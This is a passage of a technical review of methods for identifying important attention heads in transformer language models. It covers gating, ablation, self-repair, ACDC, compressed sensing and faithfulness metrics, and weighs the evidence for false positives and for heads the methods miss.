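Voita and colleagues tested their gates on English-to-Russian translation models with 48 encoder heads. On the WMT dataset, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, four were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. When they put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder, they could remove 108 heads with a drop from 29.6 to 29.06 BLEU.

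Many of the remaining heads had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word, to a grammatically related word or to the rarest word in the sentence. A subtitle model pruned to 17 encoder heads still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified in the full model.

However, they kept training the encoder's weights while the gates closed. As heads disappeared, their functions moved to other heads. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which functions a small translation model needs, but weaker evidence of which heads the original model relied on. The methods below freeze the model's weights and train only the gates.

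### Causal Head Gating

A gate's final value can be arbitrary even when the model's weights are frozen. If a head has no effect on the task, the task loss does not change its gate, so the gate's final value depends only on its starting value and random noise. A value of 0.95 may mean that the head matters for the task, or only that nothing in training lowered it.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, separate these cases by fitting the gates under two opposite pressures. Their gates are ordinary numbers between 0 and 1, with no random draws, and the objective is

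$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the target text $y$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped so that it cannot outweigh the first term. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them closed. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$.
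2. Starting from that result, fit them again with a positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$.
3. Starting from the same result, fit them with a negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$.

Starting both fits from the same point makes it more likely that a difference between $G^+$ and $G^-$ comes from the pressure rather than from the fits happening to find different solutions. Each head then gets three scores.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Predicted effect of removal |
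|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | None |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.98$ and $G^- = 0.03$ has an irrelevance score of 0.95. A single fit with a weak penalty might have left its gate open and made the head look important.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With a cutoff of 0.5, about 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax problems and 65% to commonsense questions, while about a quarter were facilitating for each. On mathematics, 53% were facilitating and 39% irrelevant. The method needs no matched prompts, so it can handle long worked solutions. It also trains only one number per head, which takes minutes.

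### Checking the scores against ablation and patching

To check the scores, Nam and colleagues removed heads in order of each score and measured the log-probability of the correct text. The log-probability fell when they removed facilitating heads, hardly changed when they removed irrelevant ones, and rose when they removed interfering ones, until none were left. This supports the three categories, but only in the setting where training produced them, because they removed heads only from a model with the $G^+$ gates applied, which had already weakened the interfering heads. The same head might have a different effect in the intact model.

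They also compared the scores with causal mediation analysis, here activation patching in the denoising direction. In one set of tasks, the prompt gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ten example pairs, such as words and their antonyms, and an eleventh to complete. They corrupted the prompt by shuffling the answers in the examples, then restored one head's clean output at a time. In the other set, the model had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA. The heads that patching identified had much higher facilitation scores than the rest on both sets ($p < 10^{-8}$ and $p < 10^{-15}$).

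This comparison tests recall better than precision. For each head, Nam and colleagues used the highest facilitation score from 10 or 20 fits, because a head might be part of one sufficient set and not another. But many heads get a high score in at least one fit, so a high maximum is weak evidence about any one head. Nam and colleagues expect their method to have higher recall and lower precision than patching.

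### Different seeds, different heads

The method needs several fits because of its most serious problem. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds and counted the heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Model and task | Facilitating with every seed | With at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, syntax | 1.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, commonsense | 3.9% | 56.6% |
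| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

On syntax, only about 14 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were classed as facilitating in all ten fits, while about 700 were in at least one. This is more consistent than chance, since if each seed independently picked a quarter of the heads, about 94% would appear at least once and practically none would appear every time. Still, the set of facilitating heads found in a single run depends largely on the seed. Interfering heads are even less stable. On syntax, 59.2% of heads were classed as interfering for at least one seed, and none for all ten.

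Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain many overlapping sets of heads, and that each set can do the task. If so, the heads that appear every time are the most likely to be necessary. Heads that appear only sometimes may be interchangeable members of different sets or artefacts of individual fits, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

Even a head that appears every time may be a general one, since a gate stays open whenever closing it would hurt the task. Nam and colleagues' contrastive version addresses this by training one set of gates to keep performance on one dataset and destroy it on another. They used it to distinguish between learning a task from examples and following a written instruction, training on five word tasks and testing on a sixth. On plurals, gates trained to disable instruction following reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only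 from 98% to 92% with examples. Gates trained to disable learning from examples were less selective, reducing accuracy to 0% with examples but also from 98% to 21% with instructions.

A head that both formats need should stay open, because closing it would hurt the format that the gates have to preserve. But the closed heads may not be the ones that the disabled format normally uses, because training rewards any combination of closed gates that makes the model fail on that format, including combinations that push the model into unusual states. The success on a held-out task makes it less likely that the gates only disrupt particular prompts, but they could still disrupt the format more generally.

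### Node pruning and the missing middle layers

In the methods so far, a closed gate means zero ablation. Haider and colleagues instead mix the head's outputs on a clean and a corrupted prompt:

$$h = m\,h^{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

One method trains hard-concrete gates on whole attention and MLP layers, on heads and on individual neurons, all in a single run. The task loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. A closed gate ($m = 0$) is an activation patch, and closing a layer's gate also removes every head in that layer.

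On IOI in GPT-2 small, node pruning with learned gates kept 21 of the 144 heads, with a logit difference of 3.20 compared with 3.18 for the full model. Edge Pruning, which gates connections and has recovered circuits planted in artificial models, kept 41 heads with almost the same logit difference. But node pruning changed the model's overall predictions more, with a KL divergence of 0.60 compared with 0.36 for Edge Pruning.

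The 21 heads differ greatly from the 26 that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. Eleven of the 21 are in the first layer and the other ten are in the last three. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 11 heads in the layers in between, including all of its previous-token, induction and S-inhibition heads. Given the number of heads in each layer, the two sets can share at most 11. If Wang and colleagues' circuit is the reference set, at least 10 of the 21 heads are therefore false positives, and at least 15 of the circuit's 26 heads are false negatives.

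The choice of corrupted prompt may explain the missing heads. The S-inhibition heads mainly signal the position of the repeated name. If the corrupted prompt has different names in the same order, that signal is the same on both prompts, and closing these gates removes very little of it. Alternatively, gate training may have found a different way to produce the right answer from the remaining components, including all 12 MLP layers, which stayed at least partly active. Zeroing or mean-ablating the missing heads inside the 21-head model would help distinguish these explanations. If their position signal still matters, performance should fall.

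### Idle heads that stay open

Training usually starts with every gate open, so a head can stay in the selected set just because the penalty was too weak or training stopped too early to close its gate. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested gates on whole heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. These gates kept 84% of the components, with 99.2% accuracy. Their own method, DiscoGP, which also gates individual weights and connections, kept 17%, with 100% accuracy. Most of the components in the larger set were therefore unnecessary for this level of accuracy. Yu and colleagues reported the version with the highest validation accuracy from each training run, which probably favours larger sets.

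Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used an objective that charges nothing for performance as long as the loss stays below a limit:

$$\lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h) + \max(0,\ d - \log r)$$

Here $d$ is the increase in loss that the gates cause, and $r$ is the permitted ratio of the new perplexity to the old one, set to 1. The gates are 0 or 1 in the forward pass, while the backward pass uses the gradient of the smooth function $\sigma(\alpha_h)$. This is called a straight-through estimator.

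They removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL this way, and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads raised perplexity to 146.82. This is strong evidence that the removed heads, as a group, weren't needed for WikiText, but it doesn't show that the other 471 heads were needed. Each $\alpha_h$ started at 5 and had to fall below 0 to close the gate. At their learning rate of 0.01, this takes about 500 of the 1,000 training steps even if every step lowers $\alpha_h$. They also kept the gates from the step that performed best on a batch of eight text samples, regardless of how many heads were still on.

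None of this matters much for Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's purpose of reducing memorisation. After seeing 16 tokens, the intact model could continue 5,590 passages from its training data word for word, and the pruned model could continue only 315. Heads that are redundant for predicting Wikipedia are therefore not redundant for everything the model does. When they instead used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, training removed a different set of 558 heads.

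### Importance with the other heads fixed or free

Learned gates and single-head tests can also give different results when both work correctly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, discuss an apparent contradiction between two earlier studies. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's heads and found that the most important ones usually had no interpretable attention pattern, while Voita and colleagues found that the heads that survived pruning usually had one. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the studies measured different kinds of importance. Disabling a head while the others stay fixed measures how much the existing model relies on it, whereas pruning with further training measures how useful the head is once the others have adapted.

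Suppose heads A and B each write a signal of 1, and the model answers correctly only if the total is at least 1. Removing either head from the intact model doesn't change its answers, so a test that keeps the other heads fixed finds neither. A gate penalty closes the gate on one of them because one head is enough. Removing the remaining head from the reduced model then makes its answers wrong. The random seed can affect which of the two heads remains.

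Both results are correct, but they support different claims. The reduced model fails without A, while the full model does not. Both models need at least one of A and B, but neither removing single heads nor a single gate fit can establish this. Wen and colleagues point out that letting the other heads adapt is more realistic, since nobody trains a model to work with one head missing. But if those heads change too much, they no longer correspond clearly to the original ones. Gates on a frozen model are a compromise, because each head keeps its weights but its inputs change as other gates close.

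With more gates, training is more likely to build a new mechanism instead of finding an existing one. Wen and colleagues prove that, for any given transformer, deleting individual weights from a sufficiently large random transformer can, with high probability, produce a close approximation. The random network has learned nothing, so its function comes entirely from the choice of which weights to delete. The theorem does not cover whole-head gates, and 144 of them allow far fewer combinations than the millions of weight gates in DiscoGP. But it means that high accuracy after pruning individual weights is not enough to show that the original model used the same mechanism.

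### Removing the circuit instead of the rest

Yu and colleagues test for missed components by removing the selected circuit and running the rest of the model, called the complement. If the complement can still do the task, the circuit is missing components that are sufficient without it. In the two-head example, a circuit containing only A would fail this test because B still gives the right answer.

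The DiscoGP paper reports that models still perform adequately after the removal of circuits found by earlier patching methods, but its results support this only weakly. It tests ACDC, an automated search that removes connections if patching them changes the output very little. On IOI, the complement of ACDC's circuit (the model with that circuit removed) chose the right name 50.6% of the time, about what guessing between two names would give. The complements of the circuits found by DiscoGP's own two versions scored 49.2% and 57.5%. On grammatical agreement, where the model chooses between forms such as "themselves" and "herself", the complement of ACDC's circuit scored 54.6%, also close to guessing. On factual questions it scored 5.0%, which is low but higher than the circuit's own 0.1%. The factual result suggests that ACDC missed useful components, but it cannot show how many of these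 were heads, because ACDC selects connections and also covers MLP layers.

A complement that fails is even harder to interpret, because removing one necessary head can break the task even if the circuit has missed many other relevant heads. Removing a general head can have the same effect. Yu and colleagues also found that removing the heads DiscoGP selected in the lower layers caused especially large drops in accuracy, which they take as evidence that earlier circuits had overlooked essential components. But Bair and colleagues found most of their universal heads in these same layers, so the drops do not show that the heads are specific to IOI.

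DiscoGP includes the complement test in its training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards a circuit that reproduces the full model's answers, and the third rewards a small one. The second is lowest when the complement gives every possible answer the same probability. In the example, the second term favors keeping both A and B, which an ordinary gate penalty does not. It can also add general heads to the circuit, because removing them from the complement is an easy way to make it fail. Because DiscoGP trains its complements to fail, their low accuracy is not independent evidence that its circuits are complete.

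## Removing heads in groups

Single-head tests miss both heads in the earlier example, where either A or B alone is enough for the right answer. They also miss both if B is a backup that writes the name only when A is missing. In the table, the model scores 1 if at least one head supplies the right name and 0 otherwise.

| Heads removed | Score if both always write | Score if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
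| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In both cases each head has an individual effect of 0, but their joint effect is 1. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction between the heads:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$$

Testing every pair would reveal this interaction, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776. The interaction may also involve more than two heads, so researchers have to choose which groups to remove.

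### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the model without these heads and found other heads writing the name. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, two copied both names about equally, and two mostly copied the subject, which is the wrong answer.

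*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response causes part of the recovery.

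A circuit that leaves out the backups can still reproduce the intact model's performance, so Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the gap

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, meaning that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same removal. Running the model without the whole circuit, as Yu and colleagues did, tests only the case in which $K$ is all of $C$.

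A set of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The published circuit is therefore incomplete, even with the backup heads included.

The paper used the same idea to check for unnecessary heads. For each head, it looked for a set of other heads such that, once they were removed, removing the head itself changed the logit difference. Every head passed, but removing some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The test is lenient because it allows a different set for each head.

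### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts. They found that another layer often compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They named this the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair.

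*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair in individual heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, resample-ablated one head at a time, and examined the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. If a head directly contributes 1.0 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.4, the other 0.6 is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing them usually still had a small effect.

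Several mechanisms can compensate for a removed head. The model's final normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size, so if removing a head shrinks the stream, everything that remains counts for more. Other attention heads can also respond, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways they do so in IOI. When the name movers are missing, backup heads attend more to the correct name and raise its score, while negative heads attend less to it and so suppress it less. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation explains little of their response.

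In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair on IOI in six Pythia models. In each model, they zeroed enough name-retrieving heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 to the logit difference, then measured how far the logit difference actually fell. They repeated the test while holding the main backup heads and two suppressing heads at their normal outputs.

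| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Actual fall | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing the whole group slightly improved performance, so even a group test would miss these heads. In the three larger ones, performance fell by 54 to 68% of the removed contribution. The larger models differ partly because their suppressing heads are weaker. These heads subtract about 25% of the normal logit difference in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, which leaves less suppression to release.

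Single-head tests may therefore be less misleading in large models, at least on this task. But the backup heads become harder to list, because more of them contribute. One head supplied 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, while it took 34 heads to supply that share in the 12B model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether self-repair is a reaction to damage at all. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. Instead of deleting the component that carried the answer, they varied its signal $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

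$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, mostly neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of those, the slope was negative, meaning they contributed more as the signal weakened. A component that switches on only after serious damage would give a bent line rather than a straight one. On IOI, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule as the later components, all with negative slopes.

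Ahmad and colleagues conclude that such components always offset part of the signal and that ablation merely releases them. But a negative slope alone does not show that a head opposed the answer before ablation, because the documented IOI backups already contributed a positive 0.57 in Gong and colleagues' intact model. In practice, this means that zeroing, averaging and resampling, which change the signal by different amounts, also trigger different amounts of self-repair.

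### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, searches for backups directly. Let $\mathcal{E}_u$ be the size of the change in the model's predictions when head $u$ is removed from the intact model, and $\mathcal{E}_{u|S}$ the size of the change when a chosen set $S$ is already missing. The score is

$$c_u = \mathcal{E}_{u|S} - \mathcal{E}_u$$

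A backup head scores highly because its effect grows once the main heads are removed. The method needs only two runs per candidate over the test prompts, but someone has to supply $S$ first.

When $S$ was the three name movers, a randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removal and 67% for the gradient method with GradDrop. The top of the ranking still contained errors, with an average precision of 0.56. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the figure fell from 94% to 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

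The score is high partly because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by removing the same three heads. Twelve further tests avoided this circularity by measuring how much performance fell when each candidate could not respond to the removal. The score's rank correlation with this drop in performance was positive in 11 of the tests but averaged only 0.12. A high score is therefore a reason to test a head further, but it is not enough to show that the head is a backup.

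### ACDC

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tests components after removing others. It works on the connections between components:

1. Choose a task, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$.
2. Start at the model's output and work backwards through the components.
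3. For each incoming connection, replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
4. If this changes the output by less than $\tau$, leave the replacement in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore the connection.

With KL divergence as the measure, ACDC removes connection $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C) < \tau$$

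ACDC applies its threshold $\tau$ to the divergence added by each removal, not to the total. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and each of 100 removals adds 0.009, ACDC makes all of them and the divergence reaches 0.9. A lower threshold limits this increase but keeps more connections that hardly matter.

The order of testing matters because each removal changes the next test. In the two-head example, ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, then has to keep the other. Heads in the same layer have no natural order, so by default ACDC uses their index numbers. Backup head 9.0 therefore comes before name mover 9.6 for no reason related to the task.

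*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that reordering heads within a layer changes the circuit with little loss of quality. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits. The two findings are compatible if "quality" means performance on the task and "identification" means agreement with a known circuit.

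In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two adapted pruning methods: Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts of the network to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning, which uses Michel and colleagues' gradient score. They used published circuits as the reference sets and compared each method's true-positive rate, or recall, with its false-positive rate, the share of components outside the reference set that the method selects.

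Most selected connections can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by Li and Janson's count. If a reference circuit contains 100 of them, a false-positive rate of 1% means 324 false positives, and precision is only 24% even with perfect recall. The published circuits may also be incomplete. Researchers found them by hand with similar interventions, and any relevant connection they missed counts as a false positive if a method selects it.

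Later results support ACDC's cumulative testing when the goal is a circuit that performs the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a gradient method that scores each connection separately. At equal circuit sizes in models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2 to 15%. One reason is that the highest-scoring connections may not form a working path.

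### Random knockouts and compressed sensing

Bair and colleagues remove heads in groups for a different reason: to estimate the effects of many heads from few evaluations. Their method comes from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering a signal with few nonzero values from a small number of measurements. It has four steps:

1. Create $m$ masks, each listing a random group of heads to zero.
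2. Run the model with each mask on the same sample of problems and record its accuracy.
3. Use a regression to estimate each head's separate effect.
4. Select the $k$ heads with the most negative estimates.

Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if mask $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, let $y$ be the list of accuracies, and let $x_j$ be the change in accuracy from removing head $j$. The method assumes that

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

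where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed and $\varepsilon$ contains noise and all interactions between heads. With 100 masks and 1,024 heads, infinitely many values of $x$ fit the data. Lasso regression chooses among them by penalising the total size of the estimated effects, which sets most of them to zero:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2m}\left\|y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x\|_1$$

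This assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much to the task. If $k$ of $N$ heads matter, the theory suggests that the number of masks needed grows roughly as $k\log(N/k)$, much more slowly than $N$. Additivity means that the damage from removing several heads together is about the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

Purely random masks may remove some heads much more often than others, so Bair and colleagues prefer masks that remove every head about equally often. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 masks that each removed 2% of the heads, or about 20, so each head was removed by only about two masks.

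That can easily produce false positives. Any given important head shares at least one mask with about 40 other heads, and the regression is needed to identify which of them caused the damage. If the masks are otherwise random, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that some other head was off in exactly the same two masks, in which case no regression can separate their effects.

The design also misses most redundant pairs. Two heads that are each off in two of 100 masks have about a 4% chance of being off together in any mask. If either head is enough for the task, the method will usually estimate both effects as zero, just as single removals would. Using more masks or removing more heads per mask would help, but removing too many heads breaks the model and hides the individual effects.

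### Two important heads in a list of five

Bair and colleagues compared their method with two exhaustive searches. One-shot greedy search removes each of the 1,024 heads individually and selects the five with the largest effects. Full greedy search removes the head with the largest effect, retests the rest without it, and repeats this until it has selected five heads. The next table shows how far Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K falls when all five heads are removed.

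| Method | Evaluations | Fall in points | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 16.21, 15.13, 18.18, 18.31, 0.28 |
| One-shot greedy | 1,024 | 47.9 | 16.21, 15.13, 13.18, 1.30, 0.28 |
| Random masks | 200 | 39.5 | 15.13, 16.21, 13.18, 30.3, 9.19 |
| Balanced masks | 100 | 48.4 | 15.13, 16.2, 12.12, 16.21, 13.18 |

The balanced method needed about one-fiftieth as many evaluations as full greedy search. Its 48.4-point result came from a favourable run. The average over three random seeds was 40.6, with a standard deviation of 6.8, and it rose to 52.4 with 300 masks. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, so most of the damage doesn't depend on using zeros.

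The 100 evaluations do not include the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three removal rates. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, which is more than one-shot greedy search needs. The method saves computation only if the settings carry over from earlier work or the search is much smaller.

They also measured how many of the one-shot search's top heads their method recovered. With 100 masks, average recall was 0.50 for the top two heads, 0.33 for the top five and 0.20 for the top ten. With 300 masks, it rose to 0.67, 0.53 and 0.27. For comparison, the two exhaustive searches share only three of their top five heads, so even full greedy search, which does the most damage, would have a recall of 0.60 for the top five.

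Bair and colleagues attribute the low recall to the small number of heads that matter. Removing just heads 16.21 and 15.13 lowers accuracy by about 35 points, and all four searches found both. An earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues independently linked them to arithmetic, which makes them the best-supported heads on the list.

Of the other three heads, 13.18 has the strongest evidence. It appears in three of the four lists. If Bair and colleagues removed the balanced method's heads in the order shown, removing 13.18 last lowered accuracy by another 8.8 points, while removing 16.2 and 12.12 lowered it by only 2.6 and 3.1. Removing five random heads lowers accuracy by 6.0 points on average, so 16.2 and 12.12 could easily be false positives.

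The problem is clearer for swearing, which Bair and colleagues measured by asking Llama-3.1-8B for swear words and counting them. All four searches ranked head 11.2 first, but no other head appeared in more than one list. Removing 11.2 alone reduced the count by 82%. Removing the balanced method's top four heads reduced it by 95%, but removing its top five reduced it by only 85%. If 11.2 is the only head that matters much, even a perfect search has a precision of 20% when it lists five heads.

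A list of fixed length includes false positives when fewer heads matter than the list holds, and leaves out relevant heads when more do. It is better to add heads to the list one at a time and stop when removing the next one does no more damage than noise would. Repeating the search with different masks also helps, because a head that matters should keep appearing while the other entries change.

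### Greedy removal from a shortlist

Kadir and colleagues used a stopping rule of this kind to look for heads that copy network information. They took the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, then repeatedly removed whichever remaining head did the most extra damage. If $\mathcal{L}(S)$ is the loss in log-probability after removing set $S$, the next head is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h\left[\mathcal{L}(S \cup \{h\}) - \mathcal{L}(S)\right]$$

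The search stopped when the next head added less than 5% of the first head's effect, or after ten heads. It took at most 255 evaluations after the initial screening.

Greedy removal selected largely different heads from the main procedure, which picked 20 heads using individual patching tests and selectivity. Greedy removal could select at most ten heads, and only three to five of them were also on the main procedure's list in each of the five models. Kadir and colleagues found the two sets equally damaging to remove and concluded that the causal signal does not depend on the search method. Their result supports a claim about the sets as groups, but not about most of the individual heads in them.

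Kadir and colleagues also argue that greedy removal can identify heads that single-head tests miss because of redundancy. This works only for heads on the shortlist. In the two-head example, neither A nor B would qualify, so the search would never remove them together. Adding some excluded heads to the shortlist after each removal could reveal backups.

### Minimum sufficient sets

*K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) instead makes redundancy part of the definition of a circuit. It looks for a small set $H$ from which any $K$ heads are enough to restore performance. In the two-head example with $K = 1$, removing A and B destroys the behaviour and putting either one back restores it, so the method correctly includes both.

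Let $S$ be performance, $M$ all the heads in the model, and $B$ the heads left after the layers that matter most are switched off. The formal condition is that, for every group $H'$ of $K$ heads from $H$,

$$S\big((M \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \ge S(B) + \epsilon\,\big(S(M) - S(B)\big)$$

Any $K$ heads meet the literal condition, because putting all of them back restores the whole model. The definition works only if the model must also perform poorly without $H$, which Chowdhary and colleagues list as a property.

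The search first zeroes five neighbouring layers at a time and keeps the quarter of layers that matter most. It then switches off all the heads in those layers and restores them in random groups, starting with groups of half the heads. If the worst of ten groups fails to reach the threshold, the search discards every head in that group. Otherwise it halves the group size, down to a minimum of $K = 10$.

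A useful head can therefore disappear because it was drawn with useless ones. The definition also suits interchangeable heads better than heads with different roles. In IOI, a group of ten heads with no S-inhibition head would probably fail, even if all ten belonged to the circuit.

Chowdhary and colleagues applied the search to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with $\epsilon = 0.25$. This made "sufficient" a weak label, because a group had to restore only a quarter of the performance lost when the critical layers were switched off. When the model judged whether sums were correct, switching off those layers lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.55, so the threshold was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For grammar the threshold was 0.59.

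The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations, reduced to at most five dimensions, rather than a measure of the model's answers. A head can make right and wrong sums easier for this classifier to separate without changing the model's answers, so some selected heads may be false positives if the goal is to find heads that affect behaviour.

Over 20 trials, some heads appeared in almost every set for grammar and for checking sums, but no heads did for word problems. The other selected heads varied between trials, and Chowdhary and colleagues suggest this may reflect several equivalent circuits. Sampling noise could also produce this variation, because each trial used a small batch of 50 examples and random groups of heads. Repeating the search on one fixed batch, then on different batches with the same random groups, would help separate these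 explanations.

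## What the selected heads are compared with

If several sets of heads can do the same task, the number of false positives depends on which set researchers treat as correct. They usually use a circuit from an earlier study. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, tests a new discovery method by counting a component as a positive if it belongs to the published circuit for the task, as Conmy and colleagues did in 2023. The new method beats older ones on IOI but falls behind ACDC on the greater-than task. That could be due to a weakness in the method or a quirk of the published circuit.

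### How a published circuit gets its score

Researchers trust a published circuit mainly for its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated this test on three published circuits while varying its details. They also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. ACDC's procedure differed in only one respect from that of the study behind the greater-than circuit, which may give ACDC an advantage on that task.

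Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the IOI circuit by ablating whole heads, although the circuit also specifies which heads pass information to which. Their test therefore left every connection between circuit heads in place, including those the circuit does not contain. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's. Scores fell when they used resampled outputs instead of averages or ablated at every token position, and rose as they computed the averages from more prompts.

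The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives a much higher score for their circuit. Scores also vary widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points, so the average can be near 100% even if the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

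One of the other circuits comes from a study of how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The circuit's accuracy dropped to zero under resample ablation, because the inserted outputs came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. This doesn't refute the study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not a complete circuit. But using the circuit as a reference set would treat it as more complete than the study intended.

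Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit must include the heads that supply information common to all the prompts, such as that the next word should be a name. These heads are unnecessary under mean ablation, so selecting one of them can be correct under zero ablation but a false positive under mean ablation.

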